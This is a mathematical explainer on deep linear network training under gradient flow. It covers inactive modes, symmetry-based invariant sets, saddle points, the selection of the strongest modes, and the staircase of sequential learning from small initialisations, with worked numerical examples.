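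In general, a mode whose weights start at zero stays there if its input direction $v_k$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that the component of the input along $v_k$ is uncorrelated with every component perpendicular to it. If we add the third mode back and leave input 3 uncorrelated with the others, mode 3 stays at zero even while mode 2 grows. If $v_k$ is not an eigenvector, the mode normally leaves zero once the network has learned something from inputs correlated with the mode's own input. An all-zero network is an exception because it learns nothing.

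If every $v_k$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, then $\Sigma$ and $M$ share their singular vectors on the input side, and all the modes separate again. Each pair of factors obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - \lambda ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - \lambda ab),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the input along $v_k$. Zero factors stay at zero, and an active mode ends at $s/\lambda$ rather than $s$. Whitening is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1.

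### How nearly real datasets meet the condition

Gidel and colleagues based their analysis of two-layer networks on this shared-singular-vectors condition, which amounts to $\Sigma$ and $M^TM$ commuting. Linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, satisfy it exactly because $M = \Sigma$. Gidel and colleagues expected it to hold approximately for classification because there are usually far fewer classes than input dimensions, so the two matrices only have to commute on a small part of the input space.

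They tested this on three standard labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For each, they wrote $\Sigma$ in the basis of the singular vectors of the input-output correlation and divided the size of its off-diagonal part by the size of the whole matrix. They also measured how far $\Sigma$ is from a multiple of the identity (the whitened case). Both measures range from 0, where the corresponding condition holds, to 1.

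| Dataset | Departure from shared singular vectors | Departure from whitened inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet (64 by 64) | 0.17 | 0.70 |

None of the three datasets is close to whitened, but all come much closer to the weaker condition. Gidel and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but their numbers give factors of about 25, 23 and 4.

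In the two-input example, the first measure equals $c/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, so MNIST's value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 and ImageNet's to about 0.17. With one active unit that has already learned mode 1, mode 2 would end at an amplitude of about 0.005 for MNIST's correlation and 0.18 for ImageNet's, compared with roughly 2 in a full fit. By this standard, a zero mode is almost permanent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and noticeably less so on ImageNet.

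The comparison may be too favourable, because a few strong input directions dominate the size of $\Sigma$ for images. An off-diagonal part that is small relative to the whole of $\Sigma$ can still be large relative to the variance along a weak direction, and the modes in weak directions are the most easily disturbed.

The theory also requires a much smaller mismatch than the datasets contain. Gidel and colleagues show that a mismatch of size $\epsilon$ causes an error of at most $\epsilon$ times the exponential of a multiple of $t^2$, a bound that soon grows too large to be useful as training continues. Their theorem on very small starts assumes an initial amplitude of $e^{-\delta}$ and a mismatch that shrinks like $e^{-\delta^2 \ln \delta}$. At $\delta = 5$, the starting amplitude is about 0.007 and the mismatch about $3 \times 10^{-18}$. Any support for the separate-modes picture on real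 images therefore has to come from experiments.

### Rotations, inclusions and linear dependence

Zeros that come from the architecture persist on any data. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) derive them from two symmetries in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*.

A rotation multiplies the weights entering a hidden layer by an orthogonal matrix $O$ and the weights leaving it by $O^T$. The two cancel in the product, so the network computes the same function. The gradient rotates in the same way, so a network that starts from rotated weights follows the rotated version of the original path.

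An inclusion places a narrow network inside a wider one by adding hidden units whose weights are all zero. With one extra group of units in each hidden layer, the matrices become

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} W_l & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} W_L & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The wide network computes the same function as the narrow one, and its gradient is the narrow network's gradient with zeros added, so it trains exactly as the narrow network would. Since rotations preserve gradient-flow paths, any rotation of an included network is trapped in the same way, even if none of its weights is zero. The three identical hidden units in the previous section are an example.

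These facts hold for any differentiable loss that depends only on the product $W$. One example is matrix completion, where the loss involves only some entries of $W$ and the network has to fill in the rest. The argument does not use the singular vectors of the full target.

Zhao and colleagues, in their work on structural invariant manifolds, show that in deeper networks the weights between unused units in neighbouring layers can have any values, provided that all the other weights of those units are zero. The connecting weights then never change, much as a mode's other factors stay fixed when two of its factors are zero.

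Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea to other kinds of layer, where a unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. They prove that gradient flow preserves four relations between units, depending on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights. Each relation applies to the incoming and outgoing weights together.

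| Property of the layer | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|
| None required | Two units have equal weights |
| Some incoming weights make a unit's output zero for every input | A unit has those incoming weights and no outgoing weights |
| A unit's output scales in proportion to its incoming weights | The weights of one unit are a multiple of another's |
| A unit's output is linear in its incoming weights | The weights of one unit are any linear combination of the others' |

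A linear layer has all four properties, and the last includes the other three. Only the last requires linearity. ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative, preserve equal weights, zero weights and positive multiples. They don't generally preserve a sum of two different units, because the ReLU of a sum isn't generally the sum of the ReLUs.

The gradient equations show why a linear layer preserves so much. Stack the outgoing and incoming weights of each unit into one vector $z_i = (q_i, p_i)$. Then

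$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = A(t)\,z_i, \qquad A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & M - W\Sigma \\ (M - W\Sigma)^T & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A(t)$ changes during training and depends on the data, but at any moment it is the same for every unit. If $z_3 = z_1 + z_2$ at the start, then the difference $z_3 - z_1 - z_2$ starts at zero and obeys the same linear equation, so it stays zero for any $A(t)$.

The number of linearly independent vectors among the $z_i$ therefore never changes during training. If there are $r$ of them, some rotation of the hidden layer leaves $r$ units active and the rest at zero, so the rank of $W$ cannot exceed $r$. In the running example, the relation $z_3 = z_1 + z_2$ limits the network to rank 2, even though all three units are active and no two have proportional weights. On whitened inputs, its lowest possible loss is $\tfrac12$, which it reaches by learning the two strongest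 modes.

The effective width of a network is the smallest number of hidden units it would need to compute its current function. In a linear network with one hidden layer, this is the rank of $W$. Each independent relation from the table lowers the maximum effective width by one. In a deeper linear network, the most restricted layer limits the rank of the whole network.

The limit depends on how many units are independent, so $W$ can reach a higher rank than it had at the start. Zero-asymmetric initialisation begins with $W = 0$, but the identity matrix in its first layer makes all the units' incoming weights independent, so the network can reach full rank. In the two-input example, the units with factors $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ are also independent, because neither pair is a multiple of the other. This is why correlated inputs could raise that network's rank to 2, while the network with a zero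 unit remained at rank 1.

Since these relations hold on every dataset, changing the data during training cannot break them, and neither can training on mini-batches (small random samples of the data). Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this in a nonlinear network with 100 hidden units, two of which started out identical. They drew a new random input and target at every step and repeated the run with three different losses. The distance between the two units' weights stayed below $10^{-50}$ for all 2,000 steps.

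### Is the list of permanent constraints complete?

Zhao and colleagues define a structural invariant manifold as a smooth set of weights that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the dataset or loss. Under a mild condition on the loss, a set that is invariant on every dataset for one loss is also invariant for all other losses.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the structural invariant manifolds are exactly the smooth sets made up of whole orbits. An orbit consists of all the weight settings that can be reached from a given one by following the gradient of the network's output at one input for a while, forwards or backwards, then switching to another input, and so on. Training on any dataset combines these directions, so the weights can't leave the orbit on which they start.

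For two-layer networks with a single output, they work out every orbit for two broad classes of activation function. The first contains smooth (analytic) functions that are not polynomials, are neither odd nor even, and have a non-zero value and slope at zero. For these functions, training is permanently restricted only when some hidden units are identical. The second contains odd, non-polynomial functions with a non-zero slope at zero, such as tanh. For these, training is also permanently restricted when units are exact negatives of each other or are zero. In both classes, every permanent constraint therefore comes from the symmetries of swapping units or reversing their signs.

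The proof relies on units with different incoming weights responding to inputs in independent ways under such activations (leaving aside weights that are exact negatives). Varying the input can then push the weights in every direction. Linear units lack this independence because the sum of two linear responses is another linear response. The theorem excludes linear activations because they are polynomials. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to all two-layer networks in their setting, but that setting still excludes polynomials.

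Linear networks have other permanent constraints besides linear dependence. The matrix $W_2^TW_2 - W_1W_1^T$, which measures how far the weights are from balanced, stays constant on any data. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows how to count the independent quantities that gradient flow conserves on every dataset, and *Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives the count for two-layer linear networks. For three hidden units with independent weights, there are exactly six, one for each distinct entry of the symmetric 3 by 3 matrix. The 18 weights of the running example can therefore move in only 12 dimensions.

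For a two-layer linear network, linear dependence and these conserved quantities account for all the permanent constraints. Each possible $A(t)$ preserves the difference $|q|^2 - |p|^2$, and over all datasets these matrices generate every linear map that preserves it and connects smoothly to the identity. By Witt's theorem, if reflections are also allowed, two sets of hidden units can be transformed into each other exactly when they have the same linear relations and the same matrix $W_2^TW_2 - W_1W_1^T$. Without reflections, the configurations that share these relations and this matrix sometimes split into separate pieces. In the two-factor system, for example, the set $a^2 = b^2$ consists of the origin and the four half-lines leading from it.

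No comparable answer is known for deep networks in general. Zhang and colleagues found no further invariant sets for their broad class of layers but left open whether others exist. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) calls finding all the conservation laws of a given architecture a fundamental question. Zhang and colleagues also ask whether particular datasets can add invariant sets. Whitened inputs do, because they keep a mode at zero even when the hidden units are independent. There is no general description of the sets that other datasets add.

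## What does the network learn when some modes never move?

From an aligned start, the network learns each active mode in full and leaves each inactive mode at zero. Suppose that all the factors of the active modes start out positive. Each active amplitude then changes at a rate of $(s_k - w_k)$ times a positive number, so it moves steadily towards $s_k$. If $A$ is the set of active modes, training ends at

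$$W = \sum_{k \in A} s_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \sum_{k \notin A} s_k^2 .$$

In the running example, switching off the mode of strength 2 leaves a network with amplitudes 3, 0 and 1. Its loss falls from 7 to 2 rather than to 0, and further training doesn't lower it.

### One end state for each subset of modes

Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, proved that if the inputs span the whole input space, gradient flow always converges to a fixed point, even from a start that isn't aligned. The loss never increases, which keeps the product $W$ bounded, and the conserved differences between layers then keep each layer's matrix bounded. For a polynomial loss, a theorem of Łojasiewicz guarantees that a bounded path converges to a single fixed point.

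At a fixed point, the gradients of the first and last layers are zero. Multiplying them by $W_1^T$ and $W_L^T$ respectively gives

$$W^T(M - W) = 0, \qquad (M - W)\,W^T = 0 .$$

So $W^TM = W^TW$ and $MW^T = WW^T$, which makes both products symmetric. Since $M$ is diagonal, this symmetry requires $s_j W_{ji} = s_i W_{ij}$ and $s_i W_{ji} = s_j W_{ij}$. Together these imply $(s_i^2 - s_j^2)\,W_{ij} = 0$, so $W$ does not mix modes of different strengths. The diagonal entries satisfy $w_k(s_k - w_k) = 0$, so the network contains each mode either in full or not at all.

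The argument holds only when the modes have distinct strengths. If two modes are equally strong, the network can also stop after learning a single mixture of them. Achour and colleagues proved a version for correlated inputs, in which the network at each fixed point has learned some components of the ordinary least-squares solution and none of the rest. They also proved that every subset of components occurs at some fixed point, provided that it has no more components than the narrowest layer has units.

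A target with $n$ modes therefore has $2^n$ possible end states in a wide enough network. The running example has eight:

| Strengths learned | Remaining loss | Two layers | Three or more layers, balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Strict saddle | Non-strict saddle |
| 1 | 6.5 | Strict saddle | Strict saddle |
| 2 | 5 | Strict saddle | Strict saddle |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | Strict saddle | Strict saddle |
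| 3 | 2.5 | Strict saddle | Non-strict saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | Strict saddle | Strict saddle |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | Strict saddle | Non-strict saddle |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | Global minimum | Global minimum |

All eight losses differ, so we can tell from the final loss which modes are missing. This isn't true of every target. With strengths 5, 4 and 3, the loss is 12.5 whether the network is missing only the strongest mode or only the other two.

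Wendin and Altafini also prove that aligned weights are at a fixed point only if they satisfy the two-zero rule for every missing mode, so a product that matches a row of the table doesn't guarantee a fixed point.

### Why every incomplete subset is unstable

If we make all the factors of an inactive mode slightly positive, its amplitude becomes positive and the loss falls, so every incomplete subset in the table corresponds to a saddle point.

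This agrees with the result that every local minimum of a deep linear network's loss is global. As Achour and colleagues recount, Baldi and Hornik proved this for one hidden layer in 1989. Kawaguchi extended it to any depth in 2016 and showed that every other fixed point is a saddle.

For two layers, we can find how fast the network leaves such a point after a small disturbance by keeping only the terms proportional to the disturbance. A missing mode $j$ can enter in two ways.

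An unlearned mode $j$ can use a free hidden unit, one with no weights to or from any learned mode. A typical disturbance then grows like $e^{s_j t}$, as it does near the origin of the two-factor system.

It can also enter through a unit that already carries a learned mode $i$. Let $\alpha$ be a small weight from input direction $v_j$ into that unit and $\beta$ a small weight from the unit to output direction $u_j$. If the learned mode is balanced, with both factors equal to $\sqrt{s_i}$, then

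$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = s_j\beta - s_i\alpha, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = s_j\alpha - s_i\beta .$$

The negative terms arise because, once the unit responds to $v_j$, it also produces unwanted output along $u_i$, which training suppresses. The sum $\alpha + \beta$ changes as $e^{(s_j - s_i)t}$, while the difference always shrinks. A missing mode can therefore replace the mode a unit already carries only if the missing mode is stronger.

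Suppose the network has learned the modes of strength 3 and 1 but not the mode of strength 2. The missing mode grows like $e^{2t}$ in a free unit and like $e^{t}$ in the unit that carries the mode of strength 1. It shrinks like $e^{-t}$ in the unit that carries the mode of strength 3.

These rates also show what happens when the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes. With two hidden units and three modes, there are three ways to fill the units. Saxe and colleagues count $\binom{r}{N}$ such families of fixed points for $r$ modes and $N$ hidden units, and note that only the family with the strongest modes is stable. (The running example has seven subsets if we also count the fixed points that leave a unit unused.) When both units are in use, a missing mode can only enter by replacing a learned one. If the network has learned the modes of strength 3 and 1, the mode of strength 2 replaces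 the weaker one. If it has learned the modes of strength 3 and 2, the remaining mode is weaker than both, so every disturbance towards it dies out. The loss is then 0.5, the lowest this network can reach.

The replacement never has to raise the loss. Turn the weakest mode's input and output directions together through an angle $\varphi$ towards the mode of strength 2, and set the unit's strength to the best value for each angle, which is $1 + \sin^2\varphi$. The total loss is then

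$$\tfrac12\left[5 - (1 + \sin^2\varphi)^2\right],$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\varphi = 0$ to 0.5 at a right angle.

### Strict and non-strict saddles in deeper networks

Adding layers slows the entry of a new mode much more than the replacement of a weak mode by a stronger one.

Suppose all $L$ factors of a missing mode have the same small size $a$. Each grows at the rate $s_j a^{L-1}$, or $s_j a^{L-2}$ relative to its size. For $s_j = 2$ and $a = 0.01$, the relative rate is 2 with two layers, 0.02 with three and 0.0002 with four. With three or more layers, the growth isn't exponential at first, because the relative rate starts near zero and rises with $a$.

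Replacement stays exponential at every depth. If a learned mode $i$ has balanced factors, repeating the calculation for weights in the first and last layers gives a growth rate of

$$s_i^{(L-2)/L}\,(s_j - s_i).$$

When the mode of strength 2 replaces the mode of strength 1, this rate is 1 for any number of layers. A very small disturbance can therefore cause a deep network that has learned strengths 3 and 1 to replace the mode of strength 1 with the missing mode of strength 2. The loss falls from 2 to 0.5, and the network then has to learn the mode of strength 1 again.

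Achour and colleagues turned this difference into a complete classification. If the learned subset omits a mode stronger than one it contains, the saddle is strict at any depth. Only subsets made up of the $k$ strongest modes can give non-strict saddles, and whether they do depends on how the zeros are spread across the layers.

To second order, slightly changing two layers can add a missing mode only if the layers between them transmit something besides the learned modes, and the layers outside them, joined end to end through the target, do too. If no pair of layers meets both requirements, the saddle is non-strict. Three matrices of rank $k$ are enough to ensure this, because changing any two layers leaves at least one of the three unchanged, and that one blocks everything except the learned modes. Balanced weights have the same rank in every layer, which explains the last column of the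 table.

Suppose the weights are aligned and a missing mode of strength 2 has factors $(0, 0, 0.5)$. The two zero factors can grow together like $e^{t}$, since their growth rate is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the saddle is strict. If the factors are instead $(0, 0, 0)$, the second derivatives for that mode are all zero. At the origin of a deep network, the loss has no negative curvature to offset a penalty on large weights, so weight decay can turn this saddle into a minimum.

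Wendin and Altafini point out that looking only at aligned weights can be misleading. In the three-layer network that has learned strengths 3 and 1, the loss has zero curvature along every aligned perturbation of the missing mode's three zero factors, so the saddle looks non-strict. The direction of exponential escape mixes two modes in one hidden unit, so it lies outside the aligned weights.

### A chosen subset or the strongest modes?

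An aligned start keeps whichever subset of modes we choose, even a poor one such as the modes with strengths 2 and 1, because the mixing weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at exactly zero and stay there. A generic start has some mixing, so stronger modes can replace weaker ones.

Bah and colleagues proved that from almost every starting point (all except a set of volume zero), the network ends with the $k$ strongest modes for some $k$. The key step is showing that almost every path avoids strict saddles. All other fixed points are global minima or non-strict saddles, where the network also contains the $k$ strongest modes for some $k$.

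With two layers there are no non-strict saddles, so training reaches the global minimum from almost every starting point. A network with $k$ hidden units learns the target's $k$ strongest modes, provided the target has at least $k$. The same holds for wider two-layer networks whose starting weights are limited to $k$ independent units.

With three or more layers, the theorem doesn't determine $k$, which could be anything from zero up to the width of the narrowest layer. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (Eftekhari, 2020) explains the difficulty for balanced weights, which is that the rank of $W$ can't change at any finite time but can drop in the limit. For example, a matrix of rank 1 can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

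The selection of the strongest mode is easiest to see in a two-layer network with one hidden unit. Let $p$ be its incoming weights and $q$ its outgoing weights, written in the coordinates that make $M$ diagonal, and suppose that both have length $\rho$, so the weights are balanced. Adding and subtracting the gradient-flow equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(q_k + p_k) = (s_k - \rho^2)(q_k + p_k), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(q_k - p_k) = -(s_k + \rho^2)(q_k - p_k).$$

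A sum $q_k + p_k$ that starts at zero stays at zero. For any two modes with nonzero sums, the ratio of the stronger mode's sum to the weaker one's grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in their strengths. The network therefore ends with the strongest mode whose sum starts nonzero.

Suppose that the unit has learned the mode of strength 2, and that its sum for the strongest mode is 1% as large. The ratio of the strongest mode's sum to the weaker mode's grows like $e^{t}$, so the two sums are equal after a time of about 4.6. After about 9.2, the weaker mode's sum is 1% of the strongest mode's. If the strongest mode's sum were exactly zero at the start, the network would keep the mode of strength 2 forever.

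*Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2022) proves this selection rule for any depth of at least two, assuming whitened inputs, balanced weights and a one-unit layer. At greater depth, the quantity that must be non-zero is $u_k^T u + v_k^T v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the output and input directions of the starting product.

Eftekhari had earlier proved that the network learns the strongest mode from a more restricted set of starting points. The starting product had to be far enough from zero, and the overlap $(u_1^T u)(v_1^T v)$ had to exceed a threshold no lower than the ratio of the second strength to the first, which is two-thirds in the running example. Chen and colleagues showed that any positive overlap is enough, and that a negative overlap also works unless $u_1^T u + v_1^T v$ is zero. Neither result covers networks in which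 every layer has several units.

### Active modes with the wrong sign

The end-state formula assumed positive factors because an active mode can still end at zero if its amplitude starts negative. Training first raises the amplitude to zero, and whether it stays there depends on the sizes of the factors.

The conserved differences imply that two factors can both shrink to zero only if they tie for the smallest size. Without a tie, the smallest factor crosses zero and the network learns the mode. For a mode with positive strength, this happens from $(0.6, 0.5, -0.4)$, but from $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$ the last two factors shrink to zero and the first ends at $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$.

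Balanced factors are always tied, so an aligned, balanced mode that starts with a negative amplitude never becomes positive. With two layers, the amplitude shrinks exponentially. With three layers, the common factor size $f$ obeys $df/dt = -f^2(s + f^3)$, so it eventually shrinks only like $1/(st)$. If a mode of strength 2 starts with factors of size 0.5, its factors are still about 0.01 at time 50. If the signs were random, each balanced mode would have an even chance of never being learned, so the formula for the end state must include the condition on signs as well as the list of active modes.

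Without alignment, a unit can usually escape by turning its input and output directions. In the one-unit network, this fails only when every sum $q_k + p_k$ starts at zero. Bah and colleagues gave an example, which Chen and colleagues restate, where the target is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If the input and output directions start equal and opposite, they stay opposite, and the whole product shrinks to zero.

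If $q_1 + p_1$ starts small but not zero, the unit still learns the strongest mode after a delay. In the two-layer equations, the ratio of $q_1 + p_1$ to $q_1 - p_1$ grows like $e^{2s_1 t}$, and the unit's overlap with the strongest mode turns positive when the ratio's absolute value reaches 1. In the running example, a ratio that starts at 0.01 takes a time of about 0.77 to reach 1, however small the weights are. With three layers, the correction slows down as the weights shrink, and the same correction can take a time of about 30 if each layer starts with size 0.1.

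### Narrow networks inside wider ones

The best solution for a narrow network remains a fixed point when we add hidden units in certain ways. In the running example, the best solution for a two-layer network with one hidden unit contains only the strongest mode. We can preserve this fixed point by adding a second unit with zero weights, as in an inclusion, or by giving the second unit the same incoming weights as the first and splitting the outgoing weights $q$ between them as $\gamma q$ and $(1 - \gamma)q$.

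Dividing the unit leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient with respect to each copy's outgoing weights equals the original gradient, and the gradients with respect to the incoming weights are $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$ times the original. All of these are zero, so the two-unit network is also at a fixed point. But the two-unit network can reach a loss of 0.5, so the narrow network's global minimum has become a saddle.

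Zhang and colleagues prove, for the same broad class of layers as before, that every fixed point of a network gives rise to fixed points of any wider network of the same depth, with the same output for every input. This general embedding theorem extends work by Fukumizu and Amari, who discovered the zero-unit and divided-unit constructions for nonlinear networks in 2000. Linear layers allow many more constructions, because the new unit's weights can be combinations of the existing units' weights as long as the existing outgoing weights change to compensate.

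In a linear network, an embedded solution is always a saddle if the wider network can reach a lower loss. In a nonlinear network, it could also be a local minimum, although under mild conditions it is a saddle.

Repeating the embedding makes the global minimum of each smaller network a fixed point of the larger one. In the running example, the global minima for zero, one, two and three hidden units have losses of 7, 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and all four are fixed points of the three-unit network. Training from very small weights can pass close to these points in turn.

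## What changes when the starting weights are tiny instead of zero?

Unlike a mode that starts at exactly zero and stays there, a mode that starts at any positive size eventually reaches its full strength. A smaller start only delays this. With two layers, the delay grows logarithmically as the starting size shrinks, and it is shorter for stronger modes. The network therefore learns the strongest mode first and the weakest last.

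To see this in detail, keep the aligned and balanced start and give every mode the same small positive amplitude $w_0$.

### How long a mode takes to grow

With two layers, the balanced equation is $dw/dt = 2w(s - w)$. It becomes easy to solve if we track the ratio of what the network has learned to what is still missing, $R = w/(s - w)$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{s}{(s-w)^2}\,\frac{dw}{dt} = 2sR,$$

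so $R$ grows exponentially at the rate $2s$ from start to finish. Solving for $w$ gives the logistic curve

$$w(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/w_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

which is the earlier formula for $w(t)$ rearranged. The mode is half learned when $R = 1$, at time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/w_0 - 1)}{2s} .$$

To go from 10% to 90% of its strength, a mode has to raise $R$ from $1/9$ to 9. This takes a time of $\ln 81/(2s)$, or about $2.2/s$, whatever the value of $w_0$. A smaller start therefore lengthens the wait without changing the rise that follows it. In the running example:

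| Strength | Half learned, $w_0 = 10^{-6}$ | Half learned, $w_0 = 10^{-12}$ | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.49 | 4.79 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 7.08 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 2.20 |

In a one-layer network that starts at zero, all three modes are half learned at the same time, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The waits grow only logarithmically as the starting value shrinks, so they stay short even for extremely small starts. With $w_0 = 10^{-300}$, close to the smallest positive number in standard double precision, the three half-learning times are only about 115, 173 and 345.

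Saxe and colleagues summarised these times as being inversely proportional to the strength of the mode, with a weak logarithmic dependence on the starting size. Weak as it is, the logarithm is what separates the modes. For two modes with strengths $s_i > s_j$, the gap between their half-learning times is roughly

$$\tfrac12 \ln(1/w_0)\left(\frac{1}{s_j} - \frac{1}{s_i}\right).$$

This gap grows without limit as $w_0$ shrinks, while the duration of each rise stays the same. If $w_0$ is small enough, the network therefore learns any two modes of different strength one after the other.

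### Plateaus in the loss

If each mode finishes before the next has grown noticeably, the loss in the running example falls from 7 to 2.5, then to 0.5, then to 0.

A start of $10^{-6}$ produces only some of these plateaus. The plateau at a loss of 0.5 is clear, since at time 4.7 the loss is 0.49 and falling at a rate of only 0.03. There is no real plateau at 2.5, because the mode of strength 2 begins to rise before the mode of strength 3 has finished. At time 2.9 the loss is already 2.3 and still falling at a rate of about 1. That is much slower than the peak rate of 8 during the first drop, so the curve visibly bends there. With a start of $10^{-12}$, the bend becomes a plateau, with a loss of 2.48 at time 5.8.

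### The step-function limit

Making the starting weights smaller separates the times at which different modes are learned more sharply, but it also delays all learning, so taking the limit to zero directly gives a network that never learns. Gidel and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by rescaling time as the starting weights shrink.

Let $\alpha$ be the starting size of each factor, so that $w_0 = \alpha^2$, and measure time in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ by writing $t = \tau \ln(1/\alpha)$. On this clock, a mode is half learned at approximately

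$$\tau = \frac1s + \frac{\ln s}{2s\,\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

and its rise from 10% to 90% lasts $2.2/(s \ln(1/\alpha))$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the second term and the length of the rise both vanish. The amplitude becomes a step function of $\tau$, equal to 0 before $1/s$ and to $s$ afterwards.

| Rescaled time $\tau$ | Modes learned in the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | None | 7 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 |
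| 1/2 to 1 | 3 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Above 1 | 3, 2 and 1 | 0 |

Convergence to this limit is slow because halving the length of a rise on the rescaled clock requires squaring the starting size $\alpha$, which doubles $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

Between steps, the network also solves reduced-rank regression, the problem of finding the linear map of rank at most $k$ that best fits the data. On whitened inputs, the solution is the sum of the target's $k$ strongest modes. Gidel and colleagues point out that the rescaled path passes through these solutions in turn, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The path thus behaves as if a limit on rank were gradually raised, although the network is wide enough to have full rank from the start.

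They also state this result for correlated inputs that share singular vectors with the target, but there it needs an extra condition. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the input along a mode's direction, the mode's step still comes at $\tau = 1/s$, but learning it lowers the loss by $s^2/(2\lambda)$. For example, if one mode has $s = 3$ and $\lambda = 9$ and another has $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the network learns the first mode first and lowers the loss by 0.5, whereas the best rank-1 fit uses the second mode and lowers the loss by 2. The intermediate points solve reduced-rank regression only if the modes have the same order by $s$ as by $s^2/\lambda$. Whitened inputs satisfy this condition, and so do linear autoencoders, where $\lambda = s$.

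Gidel and colleagues checked for the staircase in a linear autoencoder with 20 inputs generated from five underlying components plus a little noise. With two layers, the sum of the singular values of $W$ rose in nearly flat steps, one for each component, but with one layer it had no such steps.

The order of learning depends on all modes starting at similar sizes. If the mode of strength 1 starts at 0.1 and the mode of strength 3 at $10^{-12}$, the weaker mode is half learned at time 1.1, but the stronger one isn't until 4.8. Wendin and Altafini also found a balanced, aligned starting point from which sequential learning fails.

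The factors needn't start balanced. Suppose one starts at $\alpha$ and the other at zero. The amplitude starts at zero and equals $\tfrac12\alpha^2 \sinh(2st)$ while the factors are small. It soon grows like a balanced mode that started at $\alpha^2/4$, so the mode arrives only $0.69/s$ later than it would from $(\alpha, \alpha)$. In rescaled time, this delay vanishes as $\alpha \to 0$. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, recover the same staircase from a similar start, with one layer at zero and the other a small random matrix. Their steps come at $1/(2s)$ instead of $1/s$ because they measure time by the logarithm of the squared weight size.

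### Why exact zero and the limit to zero disagree

At any fixed time, a network that starts closer to zero has learned less. At time 3, the strongest mode of the running example has reached 2.87 from a start of $10^{-6}$, 0.06 from $10^{-9}$ and 0.00007 from $10^{-12}$. These values approach the result for a start of exactly zero because the solution of a smooth differential equation at a fixed time depends continuously on its starting point.

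At any fixed positive start, on the other hand, the network learns everything if training lasts long enough. By time 10, the strongest mode has reached 3.00 from all three starts. The two limits therefore give different answers depending on which comes first:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{w_0\to 0} w(t) = 0, \qquad \lim_{w_0\to 0}\,\lim_{t\to\infty} w(t) = s .$$

The two extremes are consistent because no single training time is long enough for every size of starting weights. The step-function limit lies between them, where training time increases just fast enough to compensate for the shrinking starting weights, and $\tau$ determines how many modes the network learns.

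In practice, training time is limited, so an unlearned mode can look like an inactive one. If training stops at time 5, a mode of strength 1 that started below about $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, is still less than half learned. With longer training, the unlearned mode would eventually grow and the inactive one would not.

The same two limits appear in very large networks. Martin and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together and then let the starting weights shrink. In this limit, the loss at any fixed time equals its initial value, and it falls only at times proportional to the logarithm of the size of the starting weights.

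Some learning still occurs in the fixed-time limit, although it doesn't show up in the loss. When the factors are of size $\alpha$, the terms that multiply three weights are of size $\alpha^3$, so they become negligible. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) notes that, for two-layer networks, only linear equations remain on a fixed time interval. An aligned mode then grows exponentially, as it does near the origin. All the amplitudes remain tiny, but their proportions change. The amplitude of the mode of strength 3 grows relative to that of the mode of strength 2 like $e^{2t}$, which is a factor of about 55 by time 2.

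A classifier that picks the class with the largest output is sensitive to these proportions, since multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change its choice. Its accuracy can therefore change while the loss is still flat. *The Accuracy Well* describes factorised linear networks that first become more accurate, then run into a "degeneracy bottleneck", and recover once the weights are large. A bottleneck like this is likely when one mode dominates, because every output is nearly a multiple of the same vector $u_1$ and the classifier can choose between at most two classes.

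### How small is small enough?

No real start is infinitely small, so Gissin and colleagues defined incremental learning for finite starts. Their definition uses a low fraction $q$ below one quarter and a high fraction $f$ above three quarters. Two modes with the same starting amplitude are learned incrementally if, at some time, the stronger one has reached at least the fraction $f$ of its strength and the weaker one at most the fraction $q$ of its own.

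This requirement is weaker than requiring a visible plateau. With $q = 0.1$ and $f = 0.9$, modes of strength 3 and 2 that start at $10^{-6}$ meet it, because the weaker mode has reached only about 4% when the stronger one reaches 90%. However, the loss has no plateau between them.

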